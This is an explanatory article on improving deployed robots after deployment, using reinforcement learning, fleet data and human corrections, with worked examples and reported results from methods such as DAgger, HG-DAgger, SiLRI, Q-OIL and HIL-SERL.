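# Improving robots after deployment with real-world reinforcement learning and fleet data

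## Why robots fail after deployment, and the loop meant to correct them

Robots that learn their movements from data usually work less well after deployment than in the laboratory where engineers trained them. Real-world reinforcement learning is a way to improve them after deployment. The robot attempts its task on the job, a person or a program marks which attempts succeeded, and engineers use the record to train a better version of the control software. A company can pool the records of its whole fleet, so that one robot's failure becomes training data for the rest. Researchers have trained robots on their own attempts for years, mostly at short tasks such as grasping. Since about 2025, they have applied the same idea to large general-purpose models and to jobs that last several minutes.

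### The deployment gap

Suppose a company builds a robot to fold laundry. Its engineers start by recording demonstrations, in which a person uses controls connected to the robot's arms to fold T-shirts and shorts, always on the same table and under the same lamps. A roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* said people repeat a single task hundreds of times.

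*How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) explains how the recordings are used to train a model. The model receives the camera images and the robot's state at one moment and predicts the next action, such as a set of joint angles. Training adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its prediction and what the person did. Researchers call this behavioural cloning, a type of imitation learning.

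The result is a policy, a learned program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "fold the shirt", and outputs robot movements. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, dates the turning point for such models to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2. Google made RT-2 by training a language model that also handled images to output robot actions directly.

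Now the robot moves into a customer's home. The first garment is a silk blouse, the table is dark instead of white like the laboratory's, and sunlight comes from one side. The gripper closes slightly too high, a sleeve slides underneath, and the cameras show an arrangement of cloth that no demonstration contained. This difference between the situations in the training data and those the robot meets in use is called a distribution shift. The deployment gap is the drop in performance between the two settings. If the policy folds 90 out of 100 shirts in the laboratory and 60 out of 100 in customers' homes, the gap is 30 percentage points.

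A new garment is only one source of trouble. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also lists new tasks, new arrangements of familiar objects, different preferences among users, and rare failures that the original data never covered. The policy adds to the shift too, since each small error leaves the robot in a less familiar position and makes the next error more likely. *π∗0.6* (2025), a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes robots that fold laundry, make espresso and assemble boxes. It reports that getting a robot to succeed half of the time from demonstrations alone is not hard, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard.

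Recording more demonstrations in more homes is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. Developers of language models could start with existing text. Potter says GPT-3 was trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and cites an estimate of 300 trillion for all accessible good text. Robotics has no comparable supply of data, and each hour of demonstrations requires a robot and a person to steer it. The person often cannot feel what the gripper touches, which makes delicate work clumsy. Potter believes only a fraction of these recordings ends up useful for training. Demonstrations also limit the robot to roughly the speed and reliability the person can achieve through the controls.

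Deployed robots, by contrast, record the situations that the demonstrations lack. But these records include the robots' mistakes, and a policy that copied everything in them would repeat those mistakes. Engineers therefore need a way to tell which parts of an attempt are worth copying.

### Learning from outcomes

In reinforcement learning, engineers score how attempts turn out and train the policy towards actions that lead to better scores, instead of showing it the right action at every moment. It has few terms, and a single shirt can illustrate most of them.

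The reward is the score the robot receives at each step. Wang and colleagues use the simplest version, in which the reward is 1 when an attempt ends in success and 0 at every other step. For example, a robot folding laundry earns 1 when a folded shirt lands on the pile. It earns 0 for every movement before that, however skilful, and for an attempt that leaves the shirt on the floor.

The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the attempt, usually with later rewards counted for less:

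G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is above 0 and at most 1. With γ at 0.99, a success 100 steps away is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and one 200 steps away is worth about 0.13, so discounting favours a robot that finishes sooner. With γ at 1, the return depends only on whether the shirt got folded.

A value function estimates how well an attempt will turn out from the present situation, measured as the expected return if the policy carries on as usual. Physical Intelligence compares this to chess, where the value of a position is the probability of winning from it. With γ at 1, a shirt lying flat might have a value of 0.8 because the robot folds eight in ten from there, while a shirt with a trapped sleeve might have a value of 0.4. Other scales work too. In its own system, Physical Intelligence trains the value function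 to predict the negative of the number of steps left until completion, so −40 is better than −90.

The Q-function estimates the value of one action in a situation. Suppose the sleeve is trapped and the robot can either pull it free, after which it succeeds 70 percent of the time, or fold at once, after which it succeeds 20 percent of the time. The Q-values are 0.7 and 0.2. If the current policy pulls the sleeve free 40 percent of the time and folds at once otherwise, the value of the situation is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, the same as the figure above.

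Subtracting that value from each Q-value gives the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the value function's estimate. Pulling the sleeve free has an advantage of +0.3, and folding at once has an advantage of −0.2. Training that makes high-advantage actions more likely will improve the policy, even though nobody has told the robot how to handle sleeves.

Advantages also help identify which action caused a failure. Physical Intelligence describes a robot that struggles to insert a portafilter, the handled holder for ground coffee, into an espresso machine because it earlier grasped the handle at the wrong angle. A good value function's estimate drops at the bad grasp, showing engineers where the mistake occurred. If the estimate is wrong and drops only at the insertion, training will discourage the insertion movement instead of the grasp.

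Most recent policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands that the robot carries out before it looks again and plans the next chunk. If a chunk holds 50 commands and the robot executes 50 a second, the chunk takes one second to carry out. If a sleeve slips during that second, the robot can't respond until the next chunk.

In the system that Wang and colleagues built, the Q-function therefore scores whole chunks, and it does not have to wait for the end of an attempt to learn. Training pushes the Q-value of a chunk towards

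r + γᴴV(s′)

where r is the discounted reward earned during the chunk, H is the number of commands in it, and V(s′) is the value of the situation in which the chunk ends. A chunk that pulls the sleeve free and leaves the shirt flat gets credit for the 0.8 that a flat shirt is worth, whether or not the robot spoils the fold afterwards. This matters most for tasks of three to five minutes with a single reward at the end. The system can join a good first half from one attempt to a good second half from another. The price is that an error in V spreads into Q.

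All of this experience goes into a replay buffer, a store of past steps that training draws on repeatedly. Each entry holds a situation, the chunk of actions that followed, the reward, and the situation at the end of the chunk. Wang and colleagues keep one fixed buffer of data from before deployment and another that grows as the robots work. Friday's training can therefore still use Tuesday's trapped sleeve, alongside the original demonstrations.

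By Friday, though, the policy has changed. The buffer is still useful because off-policy methods can learn from data produced by an older version of the policy, another policy or a person. On-policy methods learn only from attempts by the current version, so real robots have to gather fresh attempts after each update, which takes considerable time and causes considerable wear. But off-policy methods can misjudge actions that are missing from the data. If no recorded attempt ever lifted a blouse by its collar, the Q-value for doing so is a guess, and a policy trained to seek high Q-values will tend to choose actions whose guessed values are too high. Partly for this reason, Wang and colleagues chose a value-learning method that bases its estimates on actions present in the data.

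### The loop

Improvement after deployment is a cycle. The policy runs on the robots, which record what happens. Someone labels the outcomes, engineers update and test the policy, and the new version goes back to the robots.

The robot records data as it runs. A recorded attempt by the policy, called a rollout, contains the camera images, the joint positions and the commands that the policy issued. In many systems, a person also watches and can take over (an intervention) to prevent or repair a mistake. The log has to mark where each intervention starts and stops, so that the policy's actions that led to a trapped sleeve, for example, can be separated from the person's actions to deal with it.

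Each attempt then needs a success label, which a person or a program assigns to record whether it succeeded. This is easy in a simulator. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), which describes a test in simulated rooms, counts a coffee-pouring attempt as a success if at least 150 millilitres pass through the dripper and no more than 5 percent spills. The simulator can calculate both amounts. In a real kitchen, a person has to check for spills, or engineers have to build a program that judges from camera images and will sometimes be wrong. A wrong label does more damage here than in ordinary record-keeping because the robot is trained with that label as its reward.

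Physical Intelligence compares its update sequence to how a person learns a trade. Demonstrations teach the basics, a coach's corrections address the larger mistakes, and practice with rewards refines the rest. Robots need extensive practice. Kanishka Rao, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, said in The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* that they still learn far less efficiently than people, who adjust after one or two mistakes. Some of the work can happen away from the robots. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports that Google uses its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon to analyse failed tasks and turn real scenes into simulated training data.

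Some developers collect a large batch of attempts, train on it and release the result, while others keep updating the robots as they work. Wang and colleagues argue that training in batches adapts robots too slowly when conditions shift. Their learner trains on old and new data together and periodically sends updated versions to a fleet of 16 two-armed robots. Even if they are right about batches, more frequent releases leave less time to examine each version.

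Testing matters because an update can improve one measure and worsen another. Suppose the old policy attempts 60 shirts an hour and folds 90 percent of them, while the new one attempts 80 and folds 75 percent. Throughput, the number of successful completions per unit of time, rises from 54 to 60 an hour, but failures rise from 6 to 20. That may be acceptable for shirts but would not be for wine glasses, which a failed attempt can break. The update may also have made the robot better at folding blouses but worse at folding the T-shirts it used to fold well, which a test on blouses alone would miss.

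Once the new version is back on the robots, it behaves differently and so encounters some new situations. The robots add this experience to the buffer, and the cycle repeats. Wang and colleagues call this a data flywheel: more robots produce more experience, which improves the shared policy and makes it worthwhile to deploy more robots. Physical Intelligence likewise expects that robots' own experience could one day become the largest source of training data.

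### Where robots stand in late 2026

The best results come from factories, where the objects and the lighting vary little. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's latest VLA on November 10, 2026. The company had tried it with the robot maker Apptronik on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Humanoid robots picked loose metal brackets out of bins and placed them in the right containers, with a success rate of 96 percent, according to Gasgoo.

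凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, pointed out that this figure comes from a proof of concept and that the company did not disclose the number of trials, the length of the task or the pace of the line. These details matter because, if 96 percent refers to single brackets and failures are independent, a container of ten would be complete only about two times in three.

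The same model's success rate varies widely across other tasks. Another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives a 93 percent success rate for closing a toolbox lid, which the earlier model never managed. The success rate rose from 29 to 75 percent for taking down a hanging cup and setting it on a table, and from 0 to 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. These are large gains, but a robot that fails to sweep up rubbish about half the time is still some way from being useful in a kitchen.

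The Next Web's *A humanoid robot passed an eight-hour factory shift at Siemens’ Erlangen plant* (2026) describes a wheeled humanoid that moved plastic crates for more than eight hours, at 60 moves an hour and with a success rate above 90 percent. At that pace, a success rate of exactly 90 percent would mean six failed moves an hour, or nearly fifty in the shift, and someone would have to deal with each one.

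General-purpose language models have become a second way to control robots, mostly by writing code that moves the machine. Artificial Analysis tested how they handle distribution shift, using a simulated humanoid and ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised each task five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes, each with a different room, lighting, layout and task details. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts from a conveyor onto a cart. In the dishwasher task, all the models together got five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts. In the laundry task, no model ended an attempt with any items in the washing machine.

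These numbers will soon be out of date. Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, tracks five benchmarks in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). The share of tasks that the best policy completes at least 80 percent of the time rose from 25 to 43 percent in three months, after taking the whole previous year to rise from 17 to 25. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, the top language model finishes only one in ten, at about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task. Playground calculates that within a year that success rate would reach about nine in ten if the pace since September holds, but about a quarter if progress falls back to its two-year trend, so forecasts for late 2027 are very uncertain.

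### The feedback argument

The loop is relevant to a wider debate about the risks of AI. According to one optimistic position, the feedback argument, developers can observe the failures of AI systems in deployment and train them away before they become dangerous. On this view, an unfamiliar situation may well cause a failure, but developers can then use data from that failure to correct it. Researchers can study deployed robots to examine whether such corrections arrive in time and whether they also work in situations other than the ones that prompted them.

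## Collecting human corrections while the robot works

The simplest way to learn from an intervention is to add a recording of the person's correction to the training data. These recordings start in problem situations that the robot gets into but people rarely encounter when they do the task well.

### Compounding errors

The small errors of a policy trained by imitation compound, since each makes the next more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much this can cost. Suppose an attempt takes T steps and each wrong step costs 1. In the situations the demonstrator reached, the policy picks a different action from the demonstrator's with probability ε. In the worst case, a policy that slips once never finds its way back, and every later step is wrong too. The expected extra cost, compared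 with the demonstrator, is then at most

εT²

Suppose ε = 0.0001 and T = 1,000, which is 20 seconds of movement at 50 commands a second. If errors did not compound, the policy would average εT = 0.1 mistakes per attempt. The bound is 0.0001 × 1,000² = 100. The chance of at least one mistake in 1,000 steps is about 9.5 percent, and if the robot never recovers, that mistake ruins about half the attempt on average. This works out to about 48 wrong steps per attempt across all attempts, so the bound is only about twice this estimate. About nine attempts in ten have no mistakes, and the tenth fails partway through. Because T is squared, a task twice as long has a bound four times as high.

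Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, as a remedy. An expert demonstrates the task, and engineers train a policy on the recordings. The policy then runs, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action he or she would have taken. Engineers add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain the policy on the full dataset, and run it again to find more situations to label. In early rounds the expert may control the robot part of the time, because otherwise the expert would be labeling situations that a poor policy reaches but a better one never will.

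For a policy trained this way, the bound on the extra cost is roughly

uεT

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches. The new quantity, u, is the most one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the attempt, assuming the expert acts from then on. If the expert can always repair a mistake within five steps, u is about 5, and the bound falls from 100 wrong steps to 0.0001 × 5 × 1,000 = 0.5.

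Now suppose the robot is carrying a wine glass and drops it. No expert can repair that, so every remaining step counts as lost and u can be as high as 1,000. The bound is then 0.0001 × 1,000 × 1,000 = 100, the same as for pure imitation. The gain from DAgger therefore depends on mistakes being recoverable. Because u is a maximum, one irreversible action that the policy could take sets u for the whole task, even if every other mistake is harmless. The theorem also caps the penalty for each step at 1, so a broken glass can count for no more than the loss of the remaining steps, and the sum leaves out injuries such as a cut hand.

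The policy also has to match the expert across a wider range of situations than before, so its ε may well be higher than the 0.0001 it had on tidy demonstrations. The proof requires a number of training rounds that grows roughly with u × T, which would be thousands here, but in practice engineers stop after a handful.

### HG-DAgger

DAgger is hard to use with a human expert. A driver labelling actions for a car that doesn't respond to the steering wheel can't see the effect of their steering. If the driver's commands take effect only some of the time, the car seems to lag, and people respond to lag by overcorrecting. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore gave the person full control for uninterrupted stretches. HG stands for human-gated, because the person decides who is in control.

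It starts, as before, with demonstrations and a first policy. The policy then drives while the person watches. The person takes over only when they judge that the car has entered an unsafe situation. In the tests on a real car, the driver took control by turning the wheel, steered back to safety and pressed a button to hand control back to the policy.

The software keeps only the frames recorded under human control and discards the policy's own driving, including the seconds before the takeover. Each saved frame pairs what the policy would have observed with what the person did. Engineers add the new frames to the old data and train the next policy on everything, with no special weighting, so a frame from a narrow escape counts as much as a frame of ordinary driving. In the driving experiment, each round added about 2,000 frames to an initial 10,000, so corrections made up a sixth of the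 data after one round and almost half after five.

Discarding the policy's frames keeps its mistakes out of the training data, but then nothing in the data shows that the action that caused the trouble was bad. For example, a laundry robot trained this way may get very good at freeing trapped sleeves without learning to avoid trapping them.

Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a two-lane road, where the car had to weave between simulated stationary vehicles. Over the first 5,000 samples, the policy trained only on demonstrations collided once and left the road six times. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Because the test used only five obstacle layouts, Kelly and colleagues treat the result as a reason for further testing, not as proof. They add in a footnote that the method is unsuitable wherever the expert cannot quickly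 spot an unsafe situation and react to it. The recoverability condition applies here too, since a correction can teach recovery only if the person intervenes while recovery is still possible.

### How good the corrections are

HG-DAgger treats whatever the person does as correct. Physical Intelligence is more cautious about human takeovers in its own training runs, because they disrupt the attempt and even expert operators cannot give consistently good corrections or improve subtle aspects of the behaviour, such as its overall speed. The company uses corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot useful actions it would not have found by itself. However, its training method, RECAP, still marks every corrective action as good.

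*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from eight people supervising a simulated robot arm over 24 training runs. The study scored what people did using a strong reference policy, trained beforehand for each task, and that policy's value function. People took over after the estimated value had been flat or falling for a while, when the robot had stopped making progress. The robot's latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times, contrary to the assumption in many earlier studies that people step in when the robot takes a bad action.

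Their corrections also scored worse than their demonstrations on the same measure. People often steered towards a different solution from the one the policy was learning, for example grasping an object from the left when the policy was grasping it from the right. Either grasp would work, but a policy that has to imitate both may do neither well.

Three recent methods start from the premise that corrections are noisy, and each handles the noise differently.

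Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, observed that the noise is uneven. When people hung a decorative Chinese knot on a small hook, they all picked it up in much the same way, but their movements near the hook varied a great deal. The authors' method, SiLRI, imitates people closely where they are consistent and relies on reinforcement learning where they are not. For each situation s, the system estimates the average human action β(s) and how widely human actions spread around it. Training then adjusts the policy's action π(s) to make this quantity small:

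[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (λ(s) + 1)

The first term rewards actions with a high Q-value, and the second penalises distance from the average human action. The weight λ(s) rises when that distance exceeds the spread of the human actions, and shrinks towards zero when it doesn't. The spread is wide near the hook, so the policy can learn better actions there than the people took.

Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks with two types of robot arm. They compared it with HG-DAgger and two reinforcement learning systems, including HIL-SERL, which trains on a mixture of the robot's own attempts and human takeovers. SiLRI reached a 90 percent success rate in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed. HG-DAgger was the better method for the first ten minutes. On the knot task, though, its success rate then fell to 40 percent as clumsy corrections accumulated in the data, while SiLRI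 reached 100 percent after an hour. The gap widened when someone moved the objects mid-task. On the task of closing a bin lid, HG-DAgger's success rate fell from 93 to 7 percent and SiLRI's from 100 to 93 percent, with 15 attempts in each condition.

The operator's skill can matter too. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place, a practised operator needed 99 steps and an unpractised one needed 125. After an hour of training with each operator, SiLRI succeeded about 74 percent of the time, with little difference between the two. HG-DAgger averaged 63 percent, but the lower end of its range was 40 percent. The test involved only two people and one task, so it doesn't establish how much the operator matters.

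Humanoid robots make the problem worse, because the operator has to take over a whole body and two hands. In *ROVE* (2026), by a team from XPENG Robotics and three universities, the robot pauses while an operator in a motion-capture suit tries to match its pose. Once in control, even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hand back or fumble before they make progress. The team calls this the adaptation stage and scores it as a failure. Every ordinary step earns −1, and the last step of the adaptation stage earns −500. If the operator finishes the job 100 steps after that point, a frame from the start of the recovery has a return of about −100, while one from the fumbling 20 steps earlier has about −620. Training therefore favours the recovery and discourages both the fumbling and the robot's original mistake.

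*ROVE* also makes its value function optimistic by giving more weight to outcomes that beat its current estimate. This moves the estimate towards what the better recoveries achieved, whereas an ordinary value function would average good and bad recoveries from the same situation. Over three rounds of attempts and corrections, success rose from 45 to 80 percent at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7 percent at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger ended with a lower success rate than the policy trained on demonstrations alone in both tasks, and the robot had picked up the operators' hesitation.

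Teegavarapu and colleagues use corrections as hints about where to explore. Their method, Q-OIL, adds a small bonus b to the reward for every corrective action, which draws the policy towards the places people steered it to. A bonus like this could easily backfire. A Q-function passes value back from later steps to earlier ones, so the mistake that prompted the takeover would gain credit for the bonus that followed, and the robot would learn to get stuck. Q-OIL avoids this with two Q-functions. One, Q_task, learns from the task reward alone. The other guides the policy, and training pushes it towards

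r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the policy would take in the next situation, s′. The bonus raises the value of the corrective action itself but cannot travel further back, because the future part of the sum comes from the function that never sees a bonus. In simulation, success stayed stable across a fifty-fold range of bonus sizes. With a single Q-function, it fell as the bonus grew.

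On real robots, Q-OIL had success rates 10 to 50 percent higher than the alternatives, with almost 30 percent less human effort. In two-armed tasks, where Q-OIL was used to improve a VLA, the robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in half of 30 attempts. The best competing method, which combined imitation of the corrections with reinforcement learning, never did. Q-OIL succeeded at pouring coffee beans from a test tube 70 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the competing method, but each had only ten attempts. One person supplied all the corrections in the three single-arm tests, so they give little evidence that Q-OIL can cope with differences between people, as it is meant to.

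Each team compared HG-DAgger with its own method on a small number of tasks. Still, they used different robots and all found that plain imitation of corrections helps quickly but then limits the policy. However, all three alternatives need a reward, and therefore reliable success labels.

### Few people, many robots

HG-DAgger needs one attentive person per robot. A laboratory can afford that, but a company with 1,000 robots in use cannot employ 1,000 people to watch them. The robots could instead ask for help, and Kelly and colleagues had already found a usable signal for when to ask. Their policy consisted of several neural networks, and they recorded how much the networks disagreed each time the driver took over. In simulation, cars that started in situations with more disagreement than at a typical takeover collided about 12 times as often per metre as cars that started in situations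 with less.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) extended this to fleets. Companies such as Amazon and Waymo were by then calling on remote staff when a robot got stuck, and the paper examines which robot a free operator should help first. Its software gives every robot a priority score and sends each available person to the robot with the highest score. The version that worked best ranks robots that have stopped and need a physical reset first, then those whose networks disagree, then those that seem likely to get stuck soon. Early in training, the software leaves the stopped robots idle, because an hour of steering teaches a weak policy more than an hour of picking robots up.

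To compare methods, Hoque and colleagues divided the fleet's total reward by the human time it used. In a simulation with 100 robots and ten programs acting as supervisors, their method scored up to 8.8 times as high as the alternatives. When two people helped four real arms push blocks around, the advantage was small. They suggest this is partly because people choose freely between equally good actions, so the networks' predictions differ and the robot requests help it does not need. They also model operators as fully aware of every robot's situation and able to switch between robots instantly, which is impossible for real operators.

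Since then, researchers have tried to automate the takeover itself. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) monitors the robot for the stalled progress that prompts people to step in. At each step it estimates the value V of what the robot is doing, on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares the recent gain in V with an expected gain, adds up the shortfalls over a short window, and multiplies the total by 1 − V to get a risk score. For example, if the expected gain is 0.01 per step and V has been stuck for ten steps, the total shortfall is 0.1, assuming older steps count as much as new ones. The risk score is then 0.07 if V is 0.3, but only 0.01 if V is 0.9 and the task is almost done. The system is more likely to let the robot continue in the second case. When the score is high enough, the system searches a memory of past takeovers for a similar situation and steers the robot towards the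 good position it later reached in that case.

The paper reports 57 percent fewer human interventions and 8.6 percent higher success than HIL-SERL with a person making every correction. The share of steps under human control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 percent. The average success rate rose from 81 to 88 percent, so the 8.6 percent is a relative gain. The tests covered five tasks on one arm, with 20 attempts each, so the improvement amounts to seven extra successes in 100 attempts, which could be chance.

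A follow-up by an overlapping team, *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), suggests that it may have been. The paper compared the two systems again on a slightly different set of tasks, with 60 attempts at each task, and both succeeded 83.67 percent of the time. UniIntervene still needed less human effort, with interventions on 18.84 percent of steps against 54.03 percent for HIL-SERL. However, two of the five intervention rates for UniIntervene are identical to those in the earlier paper and may not be new measurements.

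The new system, UniIntervene++, switches between three controllers: the policy in training, a controller that steers the arm back towards the path of a successful demonstration, and a program that carries out the task as a series of set movements. The system learns from results which controller to use and receives a small penalty whenever it uses help. At intervals it also runs the policy unaided for a while, because constant help would hide how much the policy had improved. Success averaged 89.67 percent, and people controlled only 0.77 percent of steps.

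That last figure reflects who helped the robot more than how much help it needed. The system still assisted on 56 percent of training steps, although on one task, moving a ring, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 percent as it learned. Without the program of set movements, success fell to zero on both tasks where this was tested. Much of the saving therefore depends on already having a program that can do a good part of the job, which is plausible for inserting a USB plug but much less so for tidying an unfamiliar kitchen.

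Automation could let one operator serve more robots. If a robot needs a person for 34.3 percent of its steps, one operator can serve at most two robots, even if they never need help at the same time. At 14.6 percent the limit is six, and at 0.77 percent it is about 130. These limits are rough because they include only time at the controls. In both systems, a person is still responsible for stepping in when the robot does something unsafe, and watching for that takes attention even when no intervention is needed.

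### How this step goes wrong

People tend to take over late. If they wait until progress has stalled, as participants in the Q-OIL study did, the correction begins after the mistake and often from a poor position. This delay hardly matters with a crumpled shirt, but a glass that slides off a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, which leaves no time for an operator to notice, decide and act. Pausing the robot while the operator matches its pose, as *ROVE* does, would not help either. Automatic triggers can also be badly timed. Deng and colleagues warn that theirs will fire too early or too late if the value estimate is poor, and that its memory may help little with a kind of failure it has never stored.

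Zhao and colleagues found that stepping in too soon also causes problems. When operators corrected every small slip, training slowed because the policy came to depend on them. Under the rules they wrote, the operator gives a few full demonstrations at the start, then lets a robot that has gone badly astray continue until time runs out, stepping in earlier only if it has gone astray twice in the same place. This is sensible in a laboratory, where software limits keep the arm inside a small box. Customers are unlikely to accept a robot being left to continue a failing attempt, so corrections from real deployments will probably be earlier and more frequent than is best for learning.

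Operators also lose concentration. Hoque and colleagues cite research showing that people tire and cannot follow many robots at once. Staying alert probably gets harder as the robot improves, since an operator who has to act only once an hour has little to do. HG-DAgger keeps no record of errors the operator misses, because it discards everything the policy does on its own. In systems that keep whole attempts, the person labeling the outcome may still catch a missed error, but those labels can be wrong too. Zhao and colleagues note that an automatic success detector with 95 percent precision in advance testing can still make many mistakes once training starts. They had the operator correct the detector's mistakes as well, so this safeguard depended on the same person's attention.

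Even alert observers miss some errors. A memory module that is almost seated in its slot looks much like one that is fully seated, and Deng and colleagues found that a rival system built to predict failures did poorly on that task. Robots that ask for help when their networks disagree won't ask if the networks agree on the wrong action. Training on corrections doesn't fix the errors that go unnoticed, and it can make them harder to see. Suppose a fleet makes 100 errors a day and its operators notice 80. If retraining eliminated every error of the kinds they noticed, the operators would stop taking over and the fleet would appear to need no more help, but it would still make 20 errors a day.

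## Training a single skill on one robot in hours

HIL-SERL uses reinforcement learning to train on both human corrections and the robot's own attempts, which HG-DAgger discards. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used HIL-SERL to teach robots precise skills such as plugging in computer parts, usually within 1 to 2.5 hours. Many later studies build on the method or use it as a baseline.

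### How HIL-SERL works

To train a robot to push a memory module into its slot on a motherboard, for example, engineers first need a reward. An operator steers the robot through the task for about five minutes, which yields roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, and the engineers train a classifier to tell them apart from camera images. The reward is 1 when the classifier detects a fully seated module and 0 otherwise. In advance tests, the classifier is usually more than 95 percent accurate, although its errors matter more once the robot is unsupervised. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations.

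Training runs two programs at once. The actor process runs the current policy on the robot, choosing an action ten times a second, and sends the data to the learner process. The learner updates the policy on a single graphics card and sends new versions back at intervals, so the robot can keep practising during updates. The operator watches and can take over at any moment with a SpaceMouse, a kind of three-dimensional joystick.

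The learner has two replay buffers, one that starts with the demonstrations and one that starts empty. The robot's own steps go only into the second buffer, while human corrections go into both. Each training batch draws half its data from each buffer, which keeps the robot's clumsy early attempts from outweighing the human data. On the memory task, the robot collected 32,000 steps, while 20 demonstrations of at most 100 steps each come to no more than 2,000. If the learner sampled from one combined pool, demonstrations would make up about 6 percent of a batch.

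The learning algorithm is RLPD, short for "reinforcement learning with prior data", from Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*. It trains a Q-function and a policy together. For each recorded step, it adjusts the Q-function to reduce

[Q(s, a) − (r + γQ̄(s′, a′))]²

Here a is the recorded action and a′ is the one the current policy would choose in the next situation. Q̄ is a lagging copy of the Q-function that keeps the target steady. If the next action has a value of 0.8, the reward is 0, and γ is 0.97, the target is 0.776. A current estimate of 0.6 is below the target, so training raises it.

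The policy's own loss is

−Q(s, a) − αH

where a is now an action sampled from the policy, H measures how random the policy's actions are, and α is a weight that the software adjusts as it goes. The first term favours actions with high Q-values, and the second keeps the robot trying alternatives. Neither term tells the policy to copy a person. Human data affect it only through the Q-function, so the policy can abandon a clumsy correction once it finds something better.

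This freedom brings back overestimated values for actions missing from the data. Ball and colleagues reduce the overestimation with layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers inside the Q-function's network. They show that a Q-value then cannot exceed the overall size of the weights in the network's last layer, even for an action the robot has never tried. RLPD also makes several updates for every step the robot takes, to get more out of scarce data. *SERL* (2024), the predecessor of HIL-SERL, used RLPD with demonstrations but without corrections during training.

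Luo and colleagues recommend that the operator correct the robot often at first and less often later, aiming each correction at a specific mistake. They warn against long takeovers that complete the task, because these make the Q-function overestimate values, especially early in training, and can make learning unstable.

### Results and limits

The team trained 12 skills. Some involved inserting parts precisely, such as memory modules and USB plugs. Others needed two arms, such as fitting a car dashboard and stretching a timing belt over pulleys. In another, the robot used a whip to knock a single block out of a Jenga tower. Each skill took 1 to 2.5 hours to train, except the timing belt, which took six.

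Every HIL-SERL policy then succeeded in 100 out of 100 attempts, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent. Imitation policies averaged 49.7 percent. For ten of the skills, the team trained the imitation policies with HG-DAgger, using the same number of attempts and a similar number of corrections, and these averaged 54 percent. The other two skills, Jenga and flipping an object in a pan, were too fast for corrections, so the team trained their imitation policies on extra demonstrations instead. The difference grew when the robot had to chain skills together to assemble a whole IKEA shelf. It succeeded ten times out of ten with HIL-SERL and once out of ten with imitation.

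The robots also became faster, taking 5.4 seconds on average compared with 9.6 for imitation, because the discount factor makes the reward for a later success smaller. Inserting a memory module, for example, took an average of 4.8 seconds with HIL-SERL and 8.3 with imitation. With γ at 0.97 and ten steps a second, the discounted reward is about 0.23 for a success after 4.8 seconds and 0.08 for one after 8.3 seconds, almost a threefold difference.

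Corrections during training mattered more than extra demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the same system succeeded 48 percent of the time on the memory task and never on the dashboard task. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, it failed at all three tasks the team tested this way.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They train each new skill from scratch and do not know whether the method would work on much longer tasks. They also varied the starting conditions only modestly and did not test the policies in unstructured environments.

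### Editing the actions of a frozen model

HIL-SERL trains a small network that doesn't use what a VLA has already learned. But retraining a VLA with billions of parameters after every few attempts would be slow and need far more data. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise from Physical Intelligence called RL tokens (RLT), in which the VLA stays frozen and a small policy learns to edit its actions.

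The engineers first fine-tune the VLA on 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations of the task. They also train a small network to compress the VLA's internal representation of the scene into a single vector, the RL token. A second network has to reconstruct the full representation from this vector, which forces the token to retain the important information. The engineers then freeze the VLA and the token network.

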